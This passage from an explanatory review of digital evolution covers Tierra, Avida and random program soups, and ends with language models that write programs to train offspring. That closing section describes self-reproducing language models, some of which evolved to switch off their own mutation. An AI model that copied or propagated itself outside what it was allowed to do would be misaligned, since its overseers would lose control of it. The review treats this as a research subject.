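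The share of harmless errors depends heavily on the language of the genome. In DNA, several codons stand for the same amino acid, so many changes to a gene leave its protein unchanged. In Python, far fewer changes are harmless. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) found that nearly any change to a self-copying Python program broke it. For example, a few wrong letters in a file name made the program save its offspring where the system did not look. Changes to comments did no harm, because Python ignores comments. Tierra's language lies between DNA and Python, since every bit pattern is a valid instruction but a flipped bit can still destroy a template.

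Working programs can be very rare even in a language that tolerates errors. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports a test of all 209 billion possible Avida genomes of eight instructions. Only 914 of them, about one in 230 million, could copy themselves. Each genome has 200 neighbours, which differ from it by one instruction. If the 914 were scattered at random, the chance that a given one had another self-copier among its neighbours would be about one in a million. Whether a population can survive errors therefore depends more on how close together the working programs are than on how many there are.

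The share of harmless errors can also evolve within a single language. Ofria and colleagues kept Avida genomes at 100 instructions and ran 100 populations at each error rate of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% per instruction. They tested every possible single change to the most common genome in each population. A larger share of changes was harmless in populations with higher error rates. In all three groups, this share slowly fell as organisms evolved to perform more tasks, because instructions that had been idle now did something useful.

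### Survival of the flattest

If errors are frequent, an organism can leave more descendants by tolerating them than by copying itself quickly. Let μ be the average number of errors per copy (uL) and α the share of errors that are fatal (1 − ν). About e^(−αμ) of the offspring are then viable, so a strain that reproduces at rate σ grows in proportion to:

σ e^(−αμ)

*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives an example in which strain A reproduces 10% faster than strain B but has an α of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for B. A wins below 0.48 errors per copy, and B wins above that. If A were 50% faster, the threshold would be about two errors per copy.

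Claus Wilke and four colleagues tested this idea in Avida in 2001. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors for 1,000 generations, one with 0.5 mutations per genome and the other with 2. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the strain from the low mutation rate reproduced at least 50% faster than its partner, and in two of those more than ten times as fast. The team then had the two strains in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster strain won every competition at low rates but lost every one at high rates.

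The team named this result "survival of the flattest", after a common picture of evolution as a landscape. Similar genomes lie close together, and the height of the ground shows how fast each one reproduces. The fast strains were on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations slowed reproduction sharply. The slow strains were on lower, flatter peaks, where mutants reproduced almost as fast as their parents. These robust genotypes had more surviving descendants of their own and gave up nothing for others, although Caltech's announcement described them as unselfish.

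Wilke and Adami did not know what made the organisms robust. Genomes of fixed length also become more robust at high mutation rates, so organisms do not need extra code to become robust. They appear to store the same information in a less fragile form, which usually makes them slower.

Comas, Moya and González-Candelas repeated the competitions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005). In the original experiment, the winner switched from the faster strain to the slower one at between 0.88 and about 3.6 mutations per genome, depending on the pair. But all competitions within a pair used the same random starting values, which determined when each organism first got processor time. When Comas and colleagues drew new values for each competition, the average switching point rose from about 1.4 to 2.0. One pair switched at 0.5 instead of about 3.5, and another showed no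 clear pattern. The slower strains still generally won at high mutation rates, but the exact switching points are unreliable.

Comas and colleagues also doubted that the effect occurs in RNA viruses, which usually have at most about one mutation per genome. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues later confirmed it in two populations of an RNA virus (*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, 2007). They used mutagens to increase the number of mutations, so their result shows that the effect is possible in a virus but not that it is common in nature.

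### Why selection lowers the mutation rate

Both very low and very high mutation rates hinder adaptation. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) reasoned that a population with too few mutations takes a long time to learn a task. If an organism mutates faster than it can copy itself, self-replication stops.

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) looked for the best mutation rate and then tested whether populations would evolve toward it. They used populations of 3,600 organisms with genomes of 100 instructions, and rewarded 77 logic tasks. They ran 50 populations for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome. By the copy-fidelity formula, fewer than 1% of offspring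 are exact copies at that rate, so these populations must have depended on altered offspring that still worked.

The team then made the mutation rate heritable, so that an offspring's rate could differ slightly from its parent's. Some populations started well below the best rate and others above it. In both groups the rate ended up at less than a hundredth of the best rate, and the populations that started above the best rate passed through it on the way down. Populations held at the best rate typically reached about 10¹⁴ times the ancestor's fitness. Populations whose rate could evolve reached about 40,000 times the ancestor's fitness if they started above the best rate, and 17 times if they started below it.

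To find out why, Clune and colleagues made organisms with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The organisms that never mutated drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. Harmful mutations reduce the number of working offspring in every generation, while a useful one may take hundreds of generations to appear, and the lineage that could have produced it may be gone by then.

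The length of this wait depends on the landscape. In a simplified version of Avida, where the software copied the genomes, the team could put a valley of low fitness between two peaks. Mutation rates evolved close to the best value when there was no valley or only a narrow one, but fell far below it when the valley was wide. In one set of 250 competitions, the lineage with the best rate beat a lineage with a quarter of that rate 149 times. It won 242 times when one of its members started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait.

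The decline also reinforces itself, because a lineage with fewer mutations is less likely to cross the next valley, and the longer wait favours an even lower rate. Gerrish and colleagues had predicted the opposite, a runaway rise in mutation rates that could end in meltdown. Clune and colleagues reply that this prediction seems to assume a landscape without valleys.

In living things, chance and the resources needed for accurate copying keep mutation rates above zero. Software has no such lower limit, because an ordinary computer can copy a file exactly using almost no resources. Hintze reports populations of small language models that evolved to switch off their own mutation. A replicator that copies itself perfectly can spread and, in the short term, displace rivals that make errors, but it cannot adapt, just as a computer virus that makes exact copies cannot.

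## Why complexity stopped growing

Mutation kept supplying Tierra and Avida with new variants, but neither system continued to produce increasingly complex organisms. In 1991 Ray said his first communities showed open-ended evolution, which was part of his definition of life. He later reported in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long productive period Tierra always enters "permanent evolutionary stasis".

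### What counts as open-ended

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of adaptation, but researchers do not agree on an exact definition. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) adds that diversity or complexity must have no built-in upper limit. It calls life on Earth "effectively open-ended" because there are so many possible organisms that new ones should keep appearing for geological ages.

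A genome can grow longer without the organism gaining new abilities. In the Tierra run where genomes passed 23,000 instructions, Ray called the increase in size apparently open-ended, but he did not report any new abilities.

The variety of genome lengths can also grow. One Tierra run produced 366 different lengths in 526 million executed instructions, and another produced 1,180 in 2.56 billion. In both runs, fewer than a third of the lengths ever reached a population of five organisms. Adding a few instructions that do nothing is enough to create a new length, so the number of lengths is a poor measure of new adaptations.

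Evolution can produce more elaborate functions and then stop. Some of the ancestor's descendants had loops that copied two or three instructions per pass instead of one, which programmers call unrolling the loop. This takes more code but saves time because the organism repeats the loop less often. Ray cited these organisms as evidence that evolution can generate increasingly complex structures. But they still only did what the ancestor did, faster, and open-ended evolution would need such steps to continue.

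### Growing and shrinking genomes

Ray's longest early runs, with the neutral size setting, lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Genome lengths stayed in the eighties for a long period, then jumped suddenly to between 400 and 800 instructions. After that, one or two lengths would dominate for a long time, until a chaotic period ended with other lengths dominant. Ray saw no later move to a different range, except in two communities that died out when their genomes grew further.

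When Ray's settings favoured small organisms, genomes shrank. He compared mutation rates by how fast this happened, and genomes shrank fastest when about one organism in four had a mutation in each generation. The smallest organism that could still copy itself had 22 instructions and evolved overnight, over more than 1,500 generations. It executed 146 instructions to make a copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy, making it 5.75 times as efficient.

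Most of that gain came from the shorter genome, which accounts for a factor of 3.6. The rest came from more efficient code, since the ancestor executes about 10.5 instructions for each one it copies and its descendant about 6.6. This trend also has to end, because an organism cannot copy itself without the code that does the copying.

### Complexity as information about the environment

It is unclear from Ray's long runs whether the organisms of 400 to 800 instructions were more complex than the ancestor or just longer. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) proposed a measure of complexity that ignores idle code and counts only the part of a genome that stores information about the environment.

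Their method compares the genomes in a population position by position. If an organism needs a particular instruction at some position, selection removes the mutants that lack it, and nearly every survivor has the same instruction there. Where the instruction makes no difference, mutations build up until the population contains a random mixture. The entropy of position i measures how mixed it is:

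H(i) = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the population that has each possible instruction at that position. Avida's language had 28 instructions in this experiment, and with logarithms to base 28, H runs from 0 (everyone has the same instruction) to 1 (all 28 are equally common). The complexity of a genome of L instructions is then:

C = L − Σ H(i)

A position adds 1 to C if only one instruction works there, about 0.2 if 14 of the 28 instructions work equally well, and nothing if any instruction works.

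Adami and colleagues followed populations of 3,600 organisms with genomes fixed at 100 instructions. In one run, new code spread between generations 2,991 and 3,194. Using a refined version of the complexity formula that allows for dependence between instructions, they estimated the complexity of the most common genome at about 49 before the new code spread and 55 afterwards.

Adami and colleagues argue that complexity in this sense must rise as long as the environment stays fixed, because selection keeps mutations that add useful information and removes those that destroy it. The argument requires a large population that reproduces without sex, and organisms whose success depends only on their own genomes. It also implies a ceiling on complexity. They write that "simple environments spawn only simple genomes", because a genome can't store more information about an environment than the environment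 contains.

An organism's complexity, by this measure, depends on where it lives. *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia-like illness, has a complexity of almost a million base pairs in our nasal passages and close to zero in most other places, where it cannot survive. For the same reason, a change in the environment usually lowers complexity, as Adami and Cerf point out in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*.

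### Longer but not more complex

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish applied a related measure to Tierra, where it is harder to use because an organism's behaviour depends on its neighbours. He took organisms from a run of six billion instructions and set them against one another in pairs. He treated two as equivalent if they had the same results against all the others, which left 26 distinct types.

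He then estimated how many different genomes would behave like each type. The more equivalents a genome has, the fewer of its instructions matter. If a genome of 80 instructions has 32²⁰ equivalents, 20 of its instructions are in effect free to vary, and its complexity is 60.

Genomes in this run grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but their complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70, more than any of the other 25 types. An organism that first appeared after 3.3 billion executed instructions scored only 34, and most of its 397-instruction genome was idle code.

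This result is compatible with the argument that complexity must rise in a fixed environment, because Tierra's organisms are a large part of one another's environment, and that part keeps changing. Ray had also written the ancestor as a working self-copier, so it already had most of the information useful for reproducing in an empty soup.

Idle code accumulates easily when there is no penalty for length, while a high penalty makes genomes shrink. In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish looked for a setting in between. He varied the slicer power, which controls how processor time depends on size, from 0.9 to 1 in runs of up to 10 billion instructions. At 1, where there is no penalty for length, genomes grew until a single organism filled more than half the memory and could no longer reproduce.

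Complexity peaked at a slicer power of about 0.95 to 0.96. In the best run, one organism was nearly twice as complex as the ancestor. That organism appeared within the first 50 million instructions, but only simple organisms arose after 4.1 billion. Standish called this a small pilot study and did not test whether the differences between settings were statistically significant. A small penalty for length may raise peak complexity, but complexity did not keep growing at any of his settings.

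### Counting adaptations that last

A system could also keep producing new adaptations without its organisms becoming more complex. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, tried to measure this directly. They give each genotype a counter and raise it by one for every time step in which the genotype exists, on the assumption that useful genotypes tend to last. They then calculate three quantities:

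- Diversity is the number of genotypes present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by diversity.
- New activity is the sum of those counters that have just become high enough to suggest adaptation and not luck, again divided by diversity.

If a population contains three genotypes that have existed for 100, 20 and 3 time steps, its diversity is 3 and its mean activity is 123/3, or 41.

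Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the system to find out how much activity luck alone would produce. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but chance decides which individuals reproduce and die. Only activity above the shadow's level counts as a sign of adaptation.

They tested the method on Echo, a model by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, and on two collections of fossil data. For the fossils, they counted families of species instead of genotypes; the larger collection lists 7,111 families.

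| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bounded | zero | zero | Neutral shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2 | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at some moderate settings |
| 3 | unbounded | positive | bounded | The fossil record |

Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system at the time belonged to class 3, though they did not measure Tierra or Avida in this study. Their comparison somewhat favours the fossil record. Echo had to outperform a neutral shadow, whereas any biological family counted as well adapted simply because it had left fossils. Recent rocks also contain more fossils than old ones, which can make diversity appear to grow faster than it did.

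### Tierra on a network

Ray thought that more memory alone would not get Tierra out of stasis. He noted that much of the increase in complexity on Earth came in a few major transitions, such as the origin of chromosomes, sex and many-celled bodies. In Network Tierra he tried to reproduce the transition to many-celled bodies while giving the organisms a more varied world.

An organism in Network Tierra can run several processors on the same genome, and Ray treated each processor as a cell. Two cells belong to different types if they execute different instructions. The organism that started each run had ten cells (Ray and Hart, 1999, *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*). Two cells each copied half the genome. The other eight were sensory cells, which collected data on eight machines and compared the machines to recommend where to send the offspring.

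The choice of machine mattered because Tierra ran in the background on people's computers and stopped whenever a user was active. Ray (1998) recorded conditions on 148 machines over 48 hours and found 37% of them asleep. An organism sent to a sleeping machine died, while one sent to a fast machine could reproduce sooner.

Until the end of October 1997, bugs in the sensory system hid about 90% of the network from the organisms, and their sensory cells usually disappeared within a day. Once the system worked, the cells persisted. The more complicated body could therefore compete with simpler ones, but only when its extra cells did something useful.

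Ray's measure of success was the evolution of a third cell type, and he eventually found one. In some organisms the sensory work had split into at least two tasks, each performed by its own group of cells. Ray considered this the first sign of the kind of growth he was looking for. It was a small step, since the new cell type took over part of a job that the old one already did. Standish described the project's success as mixed, because the organisms stayed many-celled but their complexity did not grow as Ray wanted. Ray observed that digital organisms had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information.

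### Is the environment too poor?

Standish reports a widely held view that Tierra and Avida have fairly simple environments, whose possibilities their organisms soon exhaust. Tierra's physical environment is certainly simple, since the slicer allocates processor time fairly evenly and all stretches of memory are equally good.

Ray had expected the organisms to make up for this. Each new way of exploiting a neighbour changes the conditions for other organisms, so he thought complexity could lead to more complexity. For a while it did, as parasites, hyperparasites and cheaters evolved in turn. But *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* reports that later work found Tierra's ecological organisation tended to disappear as its organisms became better at copying themselves.

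Several experiments support the idea that the environment matters. In Avida, the complex task EQU never evolved when the experimenters stopped rewarding simpler tasks. *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines* (Auerbach and Bongard, 2014) describes virtual organisms bred for their ability to move. When complexity was penalized, complex environments produced more complex bodies than a simple one did. Ashford and colleagues report that the dynamics in Barricelli's number worlds from the 1950s lasted longer when different patches of the world had different rules.

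A richer environment may only postpone the plateau, though. Once an Avida population performs every task on the experimenter's list, it gains nothing by evolving new ones. Network Tierra's environment changed from hour to hour, and the reported gain was one cell type. The evidence that a poor environment limits complexity is therefore stronger than the evidence that a rich one would be enough to keep it growing.

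### Is the language too limited?

Ray argued that machine code like Tierra's should be able to reach any level of complexity because similar instruction sets can carry out any computation. But even if a complex program can exist, a series of small, useful changes may not lead to it.

The language did hold back one kind of adaptation. Tierra's organisms couldn't have several processors until Thearling and Ray added two instructions to the language, as they explain in *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*. They started with an organism that divided its copying between two processors. Its descendants used four, and eventually up to sixteen, sharing the work as evenly as possible. Sixteen was the most the system allowed, so evolution reached this new limit too.

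Ray compared four instruction sets. Organisms changed gradually in two of them and, at least sometimes, in sudden jumps in the other two. The instruction sets with jumps produced more evolution overall. A better instruction set might therefore raise the plateau, but nobody using Tierra has shown that one would remove it.

### Were the runs too short?

Tierra's runs were tiny compared with natural evolution. With the memory Standish used, executing 10 billion instructions allows about 15,000 generations of organisms like the ancestor. Standish points out that individual organisms on Earth changed little in complexity during the first two billion years of life. An observer of that period alone might also have concluded that evolution had stalled.

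*Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) simulates technologies that people improve and pass on. In the model, complexity grows only if random disturbances open up possible improvements and there are enough resources to find and adopt them. Under some settings growth took off early and accelerated, while under others it was slow, rare and late. The simulation stopped after 10,000 generations or when complexity passed 10,000, so "open-ended" is meant in a practical sense.

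Lack of time can't be the whole explanation for Tierra. The Avida runs in which EQU evolved lasted about 15,900 generations, about as many as Standish's runs, though with over four times as many organisms. Complexity can grow considerably in that time if the environment rewards it. Computers have become much faster since Ray's experiments, yet *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau.

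Standish also considered whether computers' lack of true randomness limits complexity. Tierra's mutations come from a short algorithm that generates random-looking numbers. An algorithm cannot create information, so in principle the whole system can never become more complex than it was at the start. This limit was probably irrelevant at this scale, because the starting system includes the Tierra program itself, which contains far more information than any of its organisms. When Standish used unpredictable hardware events as a source of randomness, the maximum complexity seemed slightly higher, but he thought the difference was unlikely to be statistically significant.

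### Are mergers missing?

Many of the major evolutionary transitions on Earth joined separate organisms into a new kind of individual. Plant and animal cells, for example, contain the descendants of bacteria that once lived on their own. Ashford and colleagues argue that systems in the tradition of Tierra and Avida generally lack this process. Their organisms mutate and compete but do not form lasting partnerships that evolve as a unit.

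Tierra came close to combining organisms into a larger one. Its social organisms could not reproduce alone, and neither could the two halves of the ancestor that Ray separated by hand. But each organism had its own genome and passed on only that. Selection could favour organisms that worked well with their neighbours, but there was no combined genome for it to act on.

Barricelli thought that mergers were the missing ingredient, but the limits of his own uniform worlds suggest that mergers are not enough. Hiroki Sayama has tried to build the possibility of larger units into the rules. In his Hash Chemistry, a hash function, which turns data of any size into a number, determines how well a group of any size reproduces. There are vastly more possible groups than possible members, so the system does not quickly run out of new groups. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) presents such systems as minimal models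 of how complexity grows. Because a hash function assigns its numbers more or less arbitrarily, these models can show that larger units give evolution more to explore, but not what would make real organisms merge.

### Are the measures inadequate?

Some of the apparent lack of progress may come from how researchers measure it. Under the 1998 classification, diversity is unbounded only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time. A soup of fixed size can hold only a limited number of organisms, and therefore of genotypes. If researchers measure diversity by counting genotypes, such a soup can never belong to class 3, whatever evolves in it.

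The test can also be too easy to pass. Maley built a series of toy models in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, and the last one showed unbounded activity. He found their success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures.

Information-based measures also have problems. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that the measure used in Avida may include information unrelated to fitness, such as traces of which mutations are most common. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* points out that when the formula is applied to a whole community at once, adding species lowers the result, because the genomes then differ at more positions.

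Standish came to doubt that individual organisms were the right thing to measure. He argues that the clearest trend on Earth since the Cambrian, about 540 million years ago, is that ecosystems have grown more complex. Ray similarly allowed that Tierra's community might have become more complex before it stalled, even though most of its organisms did not. Better measures might therefore change our picture of Tierra's early history, but they are less likely to overturn the finding that it stalled, because Ray based that finding on watching the communities and reading their code, not on these statistics.

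A deeper difficulty is that a measure has to specify in advance what it counts. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged that their counters would not directly register a new kind of component, although they expected a change as large as the origin of many-celled life to show up indirectly. *TerraLingua* (2026) makes the same criticism of most definitions of open-endedness, since nobody can fully anticipate how an open-ended system will produce something new. It describes a simulated world of AI agents, based on language models, that have no preset objectives and decide for themselves what to do. This makes it even harder to list in advance what would count as new.

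## Self-copying code that arises from random programs

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, and the Avida populations described so far also began with a hand-written self-copier. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) points out that the ability to evolve might therefore come from Avida's ancestor rather than its language. Self-copiers also occur by chance in that language. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) reports that 58 of a billion random 15-instruction sequences tested could copy themselves, or about one in 17 million. According to *Origin of life in a digital microcosm*, if the standard ancestor had been the only self-copier of that length, a thousand processors each testing a million sequences per second would have needed about 50,000 years to find it.

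That search tested each random program by itself. Later experiments put random programs together and let them overwrite one another.

### One interaction

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a soup that began with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each, with no ancestor and no fitness function. The programs use BFF, an extension of the minimal language Brainfuck, in which only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions. Each instruction moves one of two pointers (called heads) along the program, changes a byte by one, copies a byte from one head to the other, or controls a loop.

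In each epoch, the system joins random pairs of programs into tapes of 128 bytes. It runs each tape from the first byte for a limited number of steps, cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data share the tape, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner.

One self-copier that arose in this way works as follows when it comes first in the pair. Both heads start at byte 0.

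1. The write head moves one place left, which takes it round to byte 127, the last byte of the partner.
2. The program copies the byte under the read head, byte 0, to byte 127.
3. The read head moves one place right, to byte 1.
4. If the byte there is not zero, the program returns to step 1. It then copies byte 1 to byte 126, byte 2 to byte 125, and so on.

After 64 passes, the partner's half contains the program written backwards. The program is a palindrome, so the reversed copy is identical to the original.

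If the self-copier comes second, its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. When the team added one hand-written self-copier to a random soup, self-copiers took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 soups of random programs, and self-copiers took over unaided in about 40% of them within 16,000 epochs. The team detected takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress well. Only 3 of 1,000 random soups had a takeover in the first 128 epochs, so self-copiers were rarely there from the start. With mutation turned off, takeovers still occurred in about half the runs. The team concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

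### Does interaction produce the first self-copier?

Two members of that team and three other researchers later revised this conclusion (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They developed a direct test for self-copying in *BFF*. The test runs a program through five generations with random partners, repeats this on several tapes, and checks how many of the program's 64 bytes reappear in the same positions. It let them separate the first appearance of a self-copier from its takeover of the soup.

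| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup's programs write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

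The value 64 helps because this version of BFF stores the heads' positions as bytes on the tape, and heads that start 64 places apart are at matching points in the two programs.

Interaction was about six times as efficient as sampling bytes uniformly, but much of that advantage seems to come from making useful bytes more common. Random sampling that used the soup's byte proportions did better than the soup itself. This comparison favours sampling somewhat, because sampling replaces all 64 bytes at once. When mutation changed only 1% to 2% of the bytes at a time, about as many as an interaction does, mutation with the soup's proportions required 10 to 19 million programs. Only mutation with proportions that the researchers had designed still did better than the soup.

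Interaction is therefore not especially effective at finding self-copiers, but self-copiers need it to spread. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that joined too many previously copied pieces of code. Self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

### What the language must provide

Whether self-copiers arise from random programs seems to depend heavily on how long the shortest one is. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write had 60 bytes. They also designed a variant of SUBLEQ in which a self-copier needed 25 bytes. In both SUBLEQ and the variant, self-copiers spread when the team put one in the soup, but none arose from random programs in billions of executions.

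Self-copiers can be this short because they only have to copy their own description. Von Neumann's machine also had to build its offspring. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) point out in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that in program soups, the interpreter (the software that runs the code) does the building instead.

Cotler and colleagues prove that a system able to carry out every possible computation may still be unable to support self-copying. Their counterexample is a row of cells that change according to a fixed local rule. Small machines called heads move along the row, reading and writing, and a single head can perform any computation. Each head marks the cells it leaves, and a head that enters a cell marked by another stops. Heads that come close to each other also stop. A head can copy text within its own territory, but it cannot create a new head or get an existing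 one to run the copy.

General computing power is therefore not enough for self-copying, because a program must also be able to put its copy where something will run it. The BFF soup meets this requirement automatically, since the system keeps selecting tapes and running whatever is on them.

### Copying and problem-solving

Barricelli had already made copying depend on a task in his number worlds. According to Ashford and colleagues, two groups of numbers competing for the same location played a simple game, and the winner reproduced. Over time the groups evolved better strategies.

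In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave random programs tasks to solve, but copying had to arise by itself. The programs used the instruction set of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. There were 524,288 of them, each 32 bytes long, spread over 32 grids, and each grid had its own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n³ + n² + n. In 5% of pairings, a program's partner could come from any grid. Before a program interacted with its partner, the system tested it on three inputs. Passing raised the chance of an interaction from 30% to as much as 100%, minus a penalty for running longer. The system never copied a program, so one that solved its task but could not copy itself left no offspring.

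The first self-copiers to spread consisted of one pair of instructions repeated until it filled all 32 bytes. This left no room for other code, so the number of solved tasks fell as these self-copiers displaced programs that could calculate. Later self-copiers used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. One of these needs only four bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose as this type took over.

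LDIR copiers also survived mutations better, and they eventually took over even without tasks, though tasks made this happen sooner. When the team disabled LDIR and similar instructions, leaving only one of them, which copies a single byte, programs evolved a loop around that instruction. In runs without tasks, these loops had not fully taken over after ten million epochs.

Some programs also evolved to behave differently in the test, as Ofria's organisms had in Avida. One of the processor's registers held the input during the test, usually a nonzero value, but always held zero during an interaction. In a minority of runs, programs used this difference to stop early or skip copying in the test, where copying produced no lasting offspring and increased the penalty for running time. These programs only saved time, whereas Ofria's organisms evaded a rule against fast copying.

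Flawed tests can reward the wrong code in random soups too. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (Vimal, Mathis and colleagues, 2025) describes a soup of mathematical functions that take one another as inputs. The researchers added functions that tested other functions and returned extra copies of any that passed. When the number of copies was high, "trickster functions" that passed the test without doing the task could spread. For example, if the test is whether a function adds 2 and 3 correctly, a function that always returns 5 passes.

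Cicala and colleagues found that the harder polynomials depended on solutions to easier ones, much as EQU did in Avida. Populations that worked on one task in isolation solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, even though each population was 32 times as large as a single grid. Having to evolve copying lowered success rates. When the system copied programs for them, populations solved the quadratic tasks in over 96% of runs on average, compared with about 50% to 60% when copying had to evolve. For cubic tasks, the rates were 21% to 31% when the system did the copying and 4% to 7% when copying had to evolve.

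### One energy budget

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) adds energy, which programs use to run and can save or lose to a partner. The earlier experiments had no such resource. Each of the 16,384 random Z80 programs receives 24 units per epoch, can save up to 255, and uses one for every instruction it executes. Two partners run at the same time on a shared tape, each with its own processor. If their energies are E₁ and E₂, the first program executes the next instruction with probability E₁/(E₁ + E₂), so the program with more energy runs faster.

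The team added an instruction, STEAL, which takes δ units from the partner but gives the stealer only 0.8δ. If δ is 16, the stealer gains 12.8 units and 3.2 are lost. Stealing remained rare in the main experiments, even when partners were chosen at random and programs could not remember earlier encounters.

Jha and colleagues use the term "cooperators" for programs that do not steal, but these programs still reproduce by overwriting their partners. In one recorded encounter, a stealer took energy twice and became richer than its partner, a cooperator. Meanwhile, the cooperator overwrote the stealer's first instruction, which sent the stealer's processor to an instruction that stopped it. The cooperator then began copying itself over the stealer.

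Jha and colleagues argue that stealing can defeat itself. Let ε be the energy each program receives, L the number of writes needed for a copy, and α the share of stolen energy that the stealer keeps. If a program steals with every write, each write removes 1 + (1 − α)δ units from the pair's total. The pair runs out of energy before the copy is complete if:

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

With ε = 24, α = 0.8 and 11 writes, this happens when δ is above about 17. That fits a test without mutation, in which stealing fell sharply when δ rose from 16 to 32.

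However, the formula assumes that neither program has savings, and other results fit it less well. When the team made STEAL easier to evolve, stealers made up 31% of the population at δ = 16, 7.5% at 24 and 30% at 64. Their share was also about the same whether they kept 25% or 95% of what they took. The energy lost in stealing therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

A simpler model suggests that timing matters too. Its agents either cooperate or defect, and the one with more energy is more likely to overwrite the other. A defector gains 3.5 units from a cooperator, which loses 2. If the agents interact before the overwriting is decided, defectors take over. If the overwriting is decided first, a defector's gain comes too late to help it in that encounter, and cooperators take over. Two cooperators gain 2 units each when they meet, whereas two defectors lose 0.5 each. When the order could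 evolve, cooperators also took over, provided that mutual defection did not increase energy. The Z80 programs may have evolved a similar order, but the model cannot establish that they did.

In one variant, however, stealing spread through a large part of the population. In that variant, the richer program always ran first, programs could also share energy, and δ was fixed at 16.

### Why exploitation spread in Tierra

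Tierra's first parasite benefited from being shorter than its hosts. Programs in *Tapes Together Strong* can't gain this advantage because they all occupy 32 bytes. Tierra's hyperparasite, which captures a parasite's processor, is a closer match to STEAL.

The outcomes most likely differ because the two systems supply processing time differently. Tierra's slicer keeps supplying time to a captured processor, so hyperparasites can exploit parasites without reducing the time available for copying. In *Tapes Together Strong*, a stealer uses up energy that the pair needs to run, and that energy may run out before the stealer has copied itself. This is an inference, because nobody has changed only this rule in either system.

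Tierra also prevents organisms from writing over one another. The "cooperators" in *Tapes Together Strong* reproduce by overwriting their partners' code, so they could not reproduce in Tierra.

### Ordinary software

The Z80 experiments weaken the old argument that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve, because self-copying arose and then improved in an instruction set that nobody designed for evolution. However, the researchers did make the environment tolerant of errors. Every memory address wrapped around to a location on the shared tape, so a wrong address could not crash the system, and each program restarted from its first byte at every interaction.

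Operating systems normally stop a program from writing into another program's memory. A copied file does nothing until something runs it, whereas the soups keep running every program, useful or not. None of these experiments tested whether self-copying code could arise without such help.

The odds of finding a self-copier among random bytes do not apply to ordinary software, which people and AI systems write for a purpose. Many programs already contain working code for copying files and starting other programs, so a change to one of them could produce self-copying without assembling the copying code from scratch.

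## Language models that build and train their own offspring

Some language models can write programs that train other language models. Hintze used this ability to create language models that reproduce, then studied their evolution with methods from Tierra and Avida. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program produces text by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

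A language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't copy them out as an Avida organism copies its instructions. One early solution was to train a network to output its weights. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, did this, but when their network also had to classify images, training improved the classification at the expense of the copying. Hintze compares five other ways to reproduce:

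| Method | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | None | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Training from a genome | The text of a program | Sampling errors | Training a small model | Improves under selection |
| Mutating the weights | The weights, with changes | Random changes during copying | Copying a file | Dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
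| Teaching | A genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Sampling errors | Days of computing | Copies the genome well and the knowledge poorly |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | A short training run | Not tested |

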